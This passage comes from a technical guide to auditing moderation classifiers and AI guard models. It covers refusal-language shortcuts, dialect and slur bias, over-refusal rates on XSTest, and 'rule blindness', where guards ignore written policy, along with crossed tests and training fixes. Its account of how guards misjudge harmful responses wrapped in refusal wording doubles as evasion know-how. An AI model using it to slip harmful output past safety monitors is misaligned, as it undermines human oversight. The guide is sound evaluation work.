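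The pattern results from how developers build such datasets. They typically get harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without it. Most refusals really are harmless, so an annotator reviewing the labels might find nothing to correct. But the data contains no examples that combine refusal language with harmful content. A model can learn that harmful content makes a response harmful, or that refusal language makes it harmless, and for half of these responses the second rule gives the right answer regardless of what else the response contains. Training rewards both rules, and testing on held-out examples from the same data can't show which one the model learned.

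Feng and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a second dataset, GR-Train, where only 114 of 19,750 refusals carried a harmful label. The developers of a third, Aegis2, added 5,200 artificially generated safe responses, including refusals, explanations of the risk and offers of other help. In tests of nine guard models, those trained on the two unbalanced datasets were more likely than those trained on data derived from Aegis2 to classify a harmful response as harmless when it contained refusal language. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differed in other ways.

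The harassment team can look for the same problem by counting its training examples by tone and label. If they resemble the 1,000 messages used earlier, 90 of the 120 rude messages violate the policy, compared with 10 of the 880 civil ones. Training on these examples strongly rewards relying on rudeness, because tone alone predicts the label for all but 40 of them (the 10 polite threats and the 30 rude complaints). Adding more polite threats and rude complaints would make tone less predictive. A platform that licenses its classifier usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to rely on paired tests.

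## Testing whether vocabulary and dialect stand in for harm

A style test can't show whether a classifier reacts to particular words, because a slur or a word like "kill" is usually part of a message's substance, which the test leaves unchanged. To test for this, the auditor needs items that separate a message's words from what the message does.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a group of closely similar items, each with its correct label. A model passes the set only if it labels every item correctly. The harassment team can build two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, the messages share most of their words, but only one breaks the policy. In the second, both messages make the same threat in different words, so they should get the same label. The last column below shows the results of a crude rule that flags any message containing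 "break", "hurt" or "kill".

| Pair | Message | Under the policy | Word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | "I'll break your leg tonight, Priya" | violation | flags |
| Same words | "Break a leg tonight, Priya" | allowed | flags |
| Same threat | "I'm going to hurt your daughter on her bus" | violation | flags |
| Same threat | "I know which bus your daughter takes, and I would hate for anything to happen to her" | violation | passes |

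The rule classifies two of the four messages correctly but does not get both messages right in either pair. Its two errors are a false alarm and a miss, and both happen because the rule depends only on words.

The team should report both the share of messages and the share of pairs that the classifier gets right, since one doesn't determine the other. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) works out which pair scores are possible at a given accuracy. If a classifier labels a share *a* of the messages correctly, and *a* is at least half, its pair score lies between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. At 75 percent accuracy, the pair score can be anywhere from 50 to 75 percent. If it is 50 percent, half the pairs contain exactly one error, which in a same-words pair means that the classifier gave both messages the same verdict.

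The team should also score the two kinds of pair separately, because a classifier that flags everything passes every same-threat pair and fails every same-words pair.

### Dialect in the labels

A classifier can learn to treat a dialect as a sign of harm if the dialect correlates with harm labels in its training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the early evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

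Sap and colleagues also found in an experiment that annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive. Part of the original label therefore came from what the annotator didn't know about the writer. The experiment doesn't show which labels were correct, because the hint may have made some annotators too lenient. Still, a harassment team whose experts don't speak a dialect should be wary of its reference labels for messages in that dialect.

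Other researchers have found the same pattern in classifiers. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found systematic racial bias in all of them. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran an older open model called toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the Standard American English tweets.

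These averages are fairly weak evidence of bias, because the tweets also differ in content. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and relied on another model to identify the dialects. Testing pairs of messages that differ only in dialect removes the difference in content. "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", one of Ghimire's examples, mean the same thing, so no harassment policy could treat them differently. The team should ask speakers of the dialect to write such pairs, for threats as well as harmless messages, since an outsider's imitation may change the meaning.

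### Words that name groups

The same method works for words that name groups of people. Toxic-bert scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68, and the score rose to 0.90 when Ghimire changed "Christian" to "Muslim". A platform with a threshold of 0.8 would flag only the second version.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The audit included swaps of this kind, replacing words for minority groups with words for majority groups and leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores at every service, and "gay" raised them by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was small for some groups, and words for Latino people often lowered the scores.

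Hartmann and colleagues also measured errors on labelled datasets. ToxiGen consists of statements, partly written by a language model, whose hatefulness is mostly implicit. HateXplain consists of short posts written by people, often in explicit language. The table gives error rates for four of the services.

| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hate missed |
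|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

All four services missed more hate when it was implicit and raised more false alarms when the language was explicit, as we would expect if they relied on vocabulary. Differences between the datasets' definitions of hate and the services' own policies could explain part of this. The swaps avoid that problem, so they are better evidence that the words themselves matter. Hartmann and colleagues collected the data in 2024, so the error rates may have changed.

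### Reclaimed slurs

People sometimes use a slur for their own group with pride or affection. HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues released in 2021, includes harmless sentences of this kind, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", alongside hateful ones that contain the same slur. Sabadin and colleagues report that Röttger's team tested two research models and two commercial services, which labelled only about 18 to 40 percent of the harmless reclaimed slurs correctly but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. This is plausible, and it means that passing a test on one kind of alarming word is weak evidence that a model will handle another kind correctly.

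Newer systems have trouble with reclaimed slurs too. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Cohen's kappa between the systems' verdicts and the majority judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all posts, so agreement was poor at best and sometimes worse than chance. For the slur against Black people, the highest kappa was 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

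Some of this disagreement comes from missing context. The annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the models' basic prompt left this out, and WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 never received this information. WildGuard was also built to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts, and most of the systems date from 2024. The results therefore show that a platform would silence a lot of friendly speech if it applied these systems to posts without information about the author, but not that the systems would fail if given that information.

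Chance and Chang also tried a prompt that supplied the missing assumption and defined both kinds of use. It improved some models and made others worse. For ShieldGemma, which accepts a policy, they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so some of the improvement came from scoring both kinds of use more leniently.

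The harassment team should give the classifier whatever context the experts had. If the verdict depends on whether the writer belongs to the group, and the platform can't tell, the team should label the message as undecided in the reference set.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested in eleven languages whether current systems could separate hate from harmless statements that resemble it on the surface. They used HateCheck and its multilingual successor, whose cases native speakers had written or checked. The hateful statements contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. Some of the harmless ones quoted a hateful remark to condemn it.

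Sabadin and colleagues tested a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard (a guard model for 17 languages). For the four systems that produce a score, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen hateful statement scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the keyword list, they used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful cases flagged and the share of harmless cases passed. They compared both measures with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases.

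In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably below the native-speaker annotators. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had called 55 percent of the harmless cases hateful, and the fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. PolyGuard had the best English score of any system, at 0.87 compared with 0.99 for the annotators. In Hindi written in Latin script, it scored 0.54 compared with their 0.92.

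The error rates of the two larger guard models show what this means for users.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

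Sabadin and colleagues argue that false alarms and misses both occur because systems judge harm by how a message looks. Much of the hate that the keyword list caught contained words such as "gay" and "black", and the same words caused its false alarms. When the researchers restored very common words to the list, its false alarms in English rose from 53 to 70 percent and its misses fell from 61 to 46 percent. A team that raises the threshold to reduce false alarms for speakers of a dialect may likewise leave them less protected from abuse, so it needs to measure both false alarms and misses.

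The common cause is less certain for the guard models. A guard that does worse than native speakers can't reliably separate the two sets of statements, but this result doesn't show what it responds to instead. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, it may process the language poorly. The guards are also meant to judge requests to chatbots under broad safety policies, and some of the "harmless" cases may break those policies. An experiment that changed one word at a time, like the swaps by Hartmann and colleagues, would test reliance on words more directly.

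### Why false alarms alone mislead

All three guard models flagged a smaller share of harmless cases in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate there. The keyword list raised no false alarms in romanised Hindi and missed all the hate, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script and matched nothing in Latin script. A fairness report that gave only false-alarm rates would rank romanised Hindi best for all four systems.

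The harassment team might also mistake noise for a difference, because some gap between the best and worst language appears by chance even if a classifier treats them all equally. For the two larger guards, the gaps in false alarms between languages were no larger than chance would produce, while the gaps in missed hate were much larger. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with a true error rate of 10 percent in each. The expected gap was 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per language, and still 4.6 with 400. They estimate that detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest takes about 200 cases per language, and a 5-point difference about 800. The team needs that many threats and that many look-alikes in each language, because missed threats and false alarms are measured on separate samples.

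### Is behaviour a steadier target than vocabulary?

Sabadin and colleagues propose that classifiers look for harmful behaviour, such as demanding money or isolating someone from friends, instead of harmful words. People do these things in every language, but with different words. A 2016 study they cite analysed 24 chat logs of convicted groomers talking to adult decoys, and found strategies such as praise, small talk and requests for secrecy, few of which a keyword list would catch.

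This is convincing advice on how to define harm. The harassment policy already follows it, since "threatening" names something a person does. Sabadin and colleagues hypothesize that a classifier aimed at behaviour would separate harm from look-alikes about as well as native speakers in every language, and that its performance would vary less between languages. They tested only existing systems, so the study didn't test either hypothesis. The test sets they would need for grooming, coercion and scams do not exist.

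The closest available evidence counts weakly against the hypotheses. The larger Qwen3Guard separated hate from look-alikes much better than the smaller one in nine languages, with an average score of 0.81 against 0.65. But the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and not at all in romanised Hindi. If the ability to recognise what a message does carried over easily between languages, both scores should have risen more. The evidence is weak because neither model had been trained specifically to recognise behaviour.

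Behaviour also isn't always visible in the text. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a stranger grooming a child or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A classifier given only the message must treat both alike. One given the whole conversation may do better, but it also processes more private speech. Sabadin and colleagues disclose that they all have roles at Tuteliq, which develops behaviour-based detection, and they tested none of its products.

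### Alarming words in harmless requests

Chatbot guards can also react to vocabulary by blocking harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. The usual test for this is XSTest. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes it as pairing safe prompts that contain sensitive words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, with unsafe counterparts. *PGuard* (2026) reports how often several guards flagged harmless requests in XSTest, in a similar test called OR-Bench, and in real WildChat conversations treated as benign.

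| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.1% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| PolyGuard | 3.8% | 8.7% | 15.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7% | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 12.9% | 7.7% | 13.0% |

These rates are fairly low, but the guards rank differently from one test to the next. WildGuard has the lowest rate on XSTest, yet it flagged every reclaimed slur in the audit by Chance and Chang. PolyGuard flagged 3.8 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts and more than half of the harmless HateCheck cases in every language. A guard may have learned that people "kill" computer processes without learning that they quote insults to object to them. A low XSTest rate is therefore poor evidence of how a harassment classifier will treat slurs.

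A small reduction in false alarms on XSTest can also come with a higher miss rate. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent for ARBITER, a guard that considers a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt before deciding. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a faster successor that lowered the false-alarm rate to 4.0 percent but had a miss rate of 4.5 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for ARBITER.

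*IndicGuard* (2026) reports that its guard for Indian languages raised no false alarms on XSTest, which it describes as exceptional, but the guard handled only 59 percent of the unsafe prompts correctly. Scoring by pair reveals this weakness because each pair includes an unsafe prompt. The guard could get at most about 59 percent of pairs right, and one that passes everything would get none right.

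## Testing whether the verdict depends on the written policy

The style and vocabulary tests change the message and keep the policy fixed, but an auditor can also do the reverse. If a platform begins to allow something it used to forbid, the correct verdict on some messages changes, and a classifier that measures policy violations should change its verdicts on them too.

This kind of test makes sense only for a classifier that receives the policy as input. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard learned a fixed taxonomy, or list of harms, in training. They don't receive the platform's rules, so editing the rules can't affect their verdicts. A fixed-taxonomy classifier may still be valid for a policy that matches its taxonomy. The team can use the reference set to check whether it is, but has to check again whenever the policy changes. Other systems, including gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral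 and LPG, take the policy as text. A platform that uses one of them will probably assume that editing the text changes the verdicts, and the auditor should test whether it does.

### Deleting, replacing and reversing the policy

The easiest test is to delete the policy and see whether the verdicts change. *LPG* reports this test for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model run with and without step-by-step reasoning, and for DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply policies. Without a policy, both models called nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell from 27–57 percent to below 6 percent. Their verdicts therefore depended on having a policy, though perhaps not on its content.

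Deleting the whole policy also makes the result hard to score. A message can't violate a policy that isn't there, but flagging the message about the daughter's bus is still arguably common sense. It is better to delete only the clause that the message violates, because the correct verdict is then "allowed". In *LPG*'s version of this test, Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" 64 percent of the time, or 82 percent with reasoning. DynaGuard-8B, the only specialised guard in the test, switched 36 percent of the time.

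A stronger test replaces the whole policy with an irrelevant one of about the same length, such as a copyright policy, to check that the classifier isn't reacting only to the presence of a policy. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran the guard LPG on the DynaBench benchmark. LPG separated violations from compliant conversations no better with the correct policy than with one from an unrelated case. It did much better with no policy at all, probably because it reads at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and the policy text pushed out part of the conversation.

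Reversal changes what a clause permits but keeps its topic, length and position. For example, if "Users may not threaten an identifiable person" becomes "Users may threaten an identifiable person", the correct verdict on the message about the bus changes from "violation" to "allowed".

As a control, all these tests need an edit that shouldn't change any verdict, such as reordering the rules. In *LPG*'s experiments, reordering cut DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 percent. If reordering the rules changes as many of a classifier's verdicts as reversing one of them, the reversal test gives no evidence that the classifier applies the rules.

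### Crossing two rules with two messages

A classifier could pass the reversal test without reading any of the messages if they are all threats. They would all be violations under "may not" and allowed under "may", so the classifier could get every verdict right by looking for the word "not" in the policy.

A crossed design closes the loophole by combining two rules with two messages, so that each rule and each message appears once with each verdict. The harassment team might write two rules that use nearly the same words:

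- Rule A: users may degrade public officials but not private individuals.
- Rule B: users may degrade private individuals but not public officials.

| | "Dana from accounts is a worthless parasite" | "Our mayor is a worthless parasite" |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | violation | allowed |
| Rule B | allowed | violation |

Someone who knew only the rule, or only the message, would have to guess the verdict. Rule B is useful here because it is a strange policy, so a classifier that relies on the usual idea of harassment will misapply it.

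The classifier passes the set only if it gets all four verdicts right. If it guessed each verdict at random, with even odds, it would pass (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 of the time, or 6.25 percent. A classifier that ignores the rule never passes, because it gives each message the same verdict under both rules and so gets exactly two of the four right. A pass rate near zero therefore suggests that the classifier consistently ignores the rule or the message, while a rate near 6 percent suggests that its verdicts are close to random.

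### Rule blindness

Sadhu and colleagues use the term "rule blindness" for verdicts that depend on the scenario and not on the rule that governs it. Their first experiment used OmniCompliance, a collection of cases in 20 domains such as data protection, health privacy and the content policies of Reddit and X. Each case has a rule, a scenario and a statement of the outcome, such as a fine. The researchers removed the outcome statements.

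The detector was a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a text. The researchers averaged these numbers over compliant examples and over violations, then scored each new case by which average it resembled more. They measured AUROC, the chance that a violation is scored as more like a violation than a compliant case is (0.5 is guessing). With a Llama model of one billion parameters, the probe's average AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with no rule and 0.955 with a rule from another domain. Deleting the rule didn't cause a significant drop in any domain. Deleting the scenario and keeping the rule lowered the average to 0.563. Two larger Llama models also had no significant drops without the rule, and two Qwen models had small but significant drops in 2 of the 20 domains.

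This experiment can't show by itself that a detector is unable to apply a rule. The researchers refitted the probe for each condition, and the scenarios alone are enough to predict most of the labels, so even a detector that could apply the rule wouldn't need to apply it to predict them. They therefore built a crossed benchmark of 200 sets in eight domains.

In one set, the first rule lets a bank make simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps the two limits. The two scenarios concern a retail account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. To judge both scenarios correctly under both rules, a detector has to identify the type of account, find the limit for that type and compare it with the balance. The labels come from a numerical comparison, so they didn't depend on anyone's judgment.

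| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answering at once | 0.507 | 0% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed sets | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The two fixed-taxonomy guards had to fail because they never receive the rule. The results for LPG and for Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning are more informative because both models received it. The best trained probe, which read Qwen3-8B's internal activations, also shows why crossing matters. The same kind of probe had reached an AUROC of 0.911 on an earlier set of simple reversals, but most of that success probably came from detecting whether a rule sounded permissive.

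Sadhu and colleagues then gave LPG 200 violations from the crossed benchmark, each with the rule it violated and four irrelevant rules from other domains. LPG flagged 182 of them, a recall of 91 percent. When the researchers deleted the violated rule, LPG changed 44.5 percent of those 182 verdicts to "safe". When they replaced the rule with its permissive counterpart, LPG changed only 7.1 percent, or 13 verdicts. Reordering the rules changed about 7.5 percent of its verdicts, so replacing the violated rule with its opposite had no more effect than changing the order of the rules.

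Yet LPG cited the position of the violated rule correctly 91 to 95 percent of the time. The other four rules came from unrelated domains, so LPG could find the right one by matching topics, without determining what it allowed. A human reviewer who saw those citations would reasonably conclude that LPG was applying the rules, so auditors shouldn't accept a correct citation as proof that the cited clause affected the verdict.

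The abstract's claim that deleting the rule leaves accuracy unchanged for every guard tested is slightly overstated, because LPG reacted to a missing rule in nearly half the cases. The evidence that LPG fails to apply a rule comes from the reversals and the crossed sets.

The paper describes a sample of 40 sets for the reasoning test, but the reported 74.4 percent and its confidence interval of 58.9 to 85.4 percent correspond to 29 of 39, so one set seems to be missing. The researchers used one prompt and one random seed, and reasoning gave the model far more computation than a one-token answer. They acknowledge that the result shows the benchmark is solvable, but not that reasoning is necessary or sufficient.

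Other limits affect how far the findings apply to a harassment classifier. The crossed rules are regulatory, and their labels depend on comparing numbers, which a harassment policy rarely requires. A small model that answers immediately might fail because it is bad at such comparisons. Most of the models had between one and eight billion parameters. The study tested only one guard model that receives the policy, LPG, and did not test gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral. The results give good reason to suspect that fast classifiers ignore policy text, but the harassment team would still need to run the test on its own classifier.

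### Benchmarks that a word count can solve

A high score on a compliance benchmark doesn't rule out rule blindness, because some benchmarks can be solved without the rules. Sadhu and colleagues checked for this with a word-count baseline, a simple model that predicts the label from the words in a text, giving more weight to rare words and ignoring word order and meaning. If the baseline does well when given the scenarios without the rules, a high score on that benchmark can't show that a classifier uses the rules.

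On DynaBench, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.982 from the conversations alone. Human experts labelled the documents in AIReg-Bench, but the baseline still reached 0.957 because the violating documents were written in a different style. On SafePyramid, the conversations alone did not predict the label, but a word count of the rules reached at least 0.90, so the label depended largely on which rule the benchmark paired with a conversation. The researchers judged four of the seven compliance benchmarks they examined unable to test whether a detector applies rules. The baseline scored lowest, 0.574, on IFEval, where a program checks whether a response followed its instructions.

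An even cruder baseline, a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews, reached an average AUROC of 0.914 on the OmniCompliance cases, apparently because descriptions of violations sound negative. Before running any experiments, the researchers decided that their own probe should clearly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 domains. It did so in 11, and they report this as a failure.

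A high score from the word-count baseline indicates a fault in the benchmark, but it doesn't prove that any particular guard exploited that fault. On DynaBench, the baseline scored near chance when trained on the published training data and tested on the test data, so a guard trained on that data wouldn't have learned the shortcut from it.

The harassment team can run this check in minutes. It should train one word-count model on the messages and another on the rules. All four items of a crossed set should go together in either the training data or the test data. If either model does much better than chance, the team should rewrite the items before testing the classifier.

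### Larger judges under a changed definition

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, including larger general-purpose models, on prompts in five languages. They changed the definition of safety in the judge's instructions, for example by stating that sexual content was no longer unsafe, or that even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe. They measured each judge's steerability, which is the share of its verdicts that change with the definition, and its accuracy under the new definition. In general, the judges kept applying their original standard of safety.

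Other information in the instructions did affect the same judges' verdicts. On 194 prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average. Alloula and colleagues suggest that new information has little effect when it conflicts with a strong prior from training, and safety training gives models strong priors about safety.

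Some of this rigidity may be deliberate. A developer might reasonably prevent customers from turning off detection of child abuse material by editing a policy. But a platform that allows nudity in medical textbooks needs a classifier that allows it too. A developer that fixes a prohibition on purpose should record it like any other safety margin.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges much more responsive to the written policy. They tested four low-cost models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model judged records of AI agents' actions under a strict version of a safety policy and a lenient one. The strict version might forbid "any violation" and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations". Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed 32 to 71 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge,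 nearly all from unsafe to safe.

The two results may differ because the studies changed their policies in different ways. Weng and colleagues moved the threshold for harms that the judges already recognised, whereas some of Alloula and colleagues' definitions contradicted what most models learn about safety. Unlike crossing, the strict-to-lenient test also can't distinguish a judge that applies the policy from one that simply flags less when the policy sounds relaxed.

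Weng and colleagues included the control that such tests need. They rewrote policies without changing their meaning, had three annotators confirm this, and subtracted the baseline rate at which verdicts changed on identical inputs. After that subtraction, the rewrites changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts. For three of the four judges, moving the exceptions into a section at the front was the most disruptive edit. The paper's figures show that judges respond much more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although the paper concludes that they respond to both with "comparable strength". For a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rewrites caused no changes beyond the baseline.

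So the harassment team has reason to rerun the reference set even if it only moves the exception for reported abuse to the top of the prompt.

### The Policy Shift Score

Several developers have built classifiers to follow changing policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for images, along with a benchmark of 2,000 prompts that pair 265 images with different policies. The paper's Policy Shift Score (PSS) gives credit only when a model handles a change of policy correctly.

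To calculate it, they group the prompts that share an image and a category of risk. Within each group, they take every pair of prompts whose correct verdicts differ. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right. Then

group score = correct pairs / all pairs with different correct verdicts,

and the PSS is the average of the group scores.

One of the benchmark's policies, for halal and kosher communities, blocks pork and allows beef. Another, for Hindu communities, blocks beef and allows pork. The correct verdicts for a photo of a bacon sandwich are therefore "block" under the first policy and "pass" under the second, which makes one pair. A model that blocks the photo under both policies has an accuracy of 50 percent but a group score of 0, because it must get both verdicts right to score 1. If the group also includes a policy based on Japanese etiquette, which allows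 pork, there are two pairs, because the halal and kosher verdict differs from each of the others. A model that gets the first two verdicts right but blocks the photo under the Japanese policy gets one of the two pairs right and scores 0.5.

Ordinary F1 can hide this failure completely. Half the prompts in the benchmark should be blocked, so a model that blocks everything has a precision of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of about 67 percent, but a PSS of 0. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would give a PSS of about 25 percent. The table shows average scores over policies like those in PolicyShiftGuard's training data and policies held out from it.

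| Model | F1 | PSS | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 | 0.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.2 s |

GuardReasoner, a specialised guard, has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes. PolicyShiftGuard was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the training raised PSS from 4.8 to 72.1. This is strong evidence that a small, fast classifier can learn to follow policy text. PolicyShiftGuard's PSS was nearly as high on the 12 held-out policies as on the familiar ones (70.4 against 73.8), but its accuracy fell from 86.3 to 69.9 percent. People scored 90 percent on the held-out policies.

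The PSS is a reversal test, so a model could get part of its score by blocking more whenever a policy sounds strict. The benchmark's policies could be used to rule this out. The bacon sandwich should be blocked under the halal policy and allowed under the Hindu one, and a photo of a beef burger should get the opposite verdicts. The two photos and two policies therefore form a crossed set, but Song and colleagues don't report results for such sets. Their study also covers only still images and mainly English policies in a uniform format, which are probably easier to follow than a long harassment policy with scattered exceptions.

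### Comparing the repairs

Step-by-step reasoning requires no new training, and it produced the only good result on the crossed benchmark. On the image benchmark, it raised the PSS of Qwen3.5-35B, a general-purpose model, from 18.6 to 29.8, but it also increased the time per image from 0.12 to 13.1 seconds. That delay might be acceptable for an appeal but probably not for every message on a platform.

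Reasoning didn't help PolicyShiftGuard. After the first stage of training, the 7B version that gave short answers had an F1 of 72.9, compared with 64.0 for a version trained to reason on the same examples. The gap was wider after the second stage, but the two versions were also trained differently in that stage. Reasoning may help mainly when a model hasn't learned to apply policies directly.

The second stage trains the model on contradictory policies, as CoPE's developers did for text. Each image appears with one policy that blocks it and one that allows it. Let s(block) and s(pass) be the model's scores for "unsafe" under the two policies. Training adds a penalty of

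max(0, m − [s(block) − s(pass)]),

which disappears only when the blocking policy produces a score at least m higher than the other. The image is the same in both prompts, so the model can't reduce this penalty by recognising dangerous-looking content. Without the penalty, the 7B model's F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9, even though it trained on the same kind of paired examples. The comparison between the two policies seems to matter more than the extra data.

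LPG's training data may explain why it didn't learn the same thing. Its developers varied the list of policies between examples, but every unsafe example came with the rule it violated, and *LPG* doesn't describe deliberately pairing the same content with opposite verdicts. If the content was usually enough to predict the verdict, LPG could do well in training without learning what the rules allowed.

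*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) applies the contradictory-policy approach to records of AI agents' actions. It changes a permission, threshold or exception in the policy while keeping the record fixed, and also changes what the agent did while keeping the policy fixed. On the paper's own test, the 4B version of AdaGuard was 89.3 percent accurate and DynaGuard-8B was 64.1 percent accurate. On DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers built, AdaGuard scored 71.8 percent and DynaGuard scored 80.1 percent. Each guard did better on its own developers' test, so training on changing policies doesn't guarantee that a guard will handle unfamiliar kinds of policies.

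Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter model, answers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as "Does this content promote violence?", instead of applying a long policy. Its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The developers trained it on 54.1 million examples, many of which pair the same content with one question whose answer is yes and another whose answer is no. For a plan to burn down a house while people sleep, the answer is yes to the question about violence but no to a question about some other harm. A model that had learned only to recognise unsafe content would answer yes to both.

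*Shieldstral* reports a test of adaptability that used new categories, written to differ from those in training. The developers asked the model each question about texts that matched it and about texts describing a closely related harm, such as kidnapping for a question about physical violence. The model reached an F1 of 91.3 percent, compared with 94.1 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters and reasons before it answers. The developers also measured the effect of the training data on a similar validation set. Training on public datasets alone gave an F1 of 61.1 percent, adding the specially written contrasting examples raised it to 84.4, and combining several trained versions of the model raised it to 88.7. These scores are less impressive than they look, because about 62 percent of the correct answers in that set were yes, so a model that always answered yes would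 have had an F1 of about 77 percent.

This test shows that Shieldstral can tell related harms apart, but not that it can follow a reversed rule. A classifier could do well on the test by matching the question's topic to the text's.

However, the classifier may not need to follow such a rule if it answers separate questions. The harassment team could ask it about each of the policy's five conditions and combine the answers with ordinary code. If the platform then created an exception for public officials, the team would add a question about whether the target is one and change a line of code. Song and colleagues produced their benchmark labels similarly. They had models record facts about each image, then applied coded rules to those facts.

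Asking about each condition separately takes several questions per message instead of one, and an error on any condition can make the verdict wrong. The team would also have to test the questions. It could reuse the crossed set, asking whether each of the two messages degrades a private individual and whether it degrades a public official. If the classifier answers yes all four times, it is detecting the insult without distinguishing between the targets.

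## Checking the labels against outcomes

The tests so far compare the classifier's verdicts with the policy, or with labels that people made by applying it. A classifier can pass all of them and still miss the harm the policy exists to prevent, because the labels may miss it too. Suppose the platform labels a message as harassment if its recipient reports it, and as harmless otherwise. Someone who receives the message about the daughter's bus may be too frightened of the sender to report it. A classifier that matched these labels perfectly would then let the message through and still have a measured accuracy of 100%.

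Labels from policy experts avoid that mistake, but the experts see only the text and can't tell what happened to the recipient. Finding out requires criterion evidence, a relation between the classifier's score and an outcome observed outside the classifier, such as an injury, a diagnosis or a reversed appeal. The audit has five steps.

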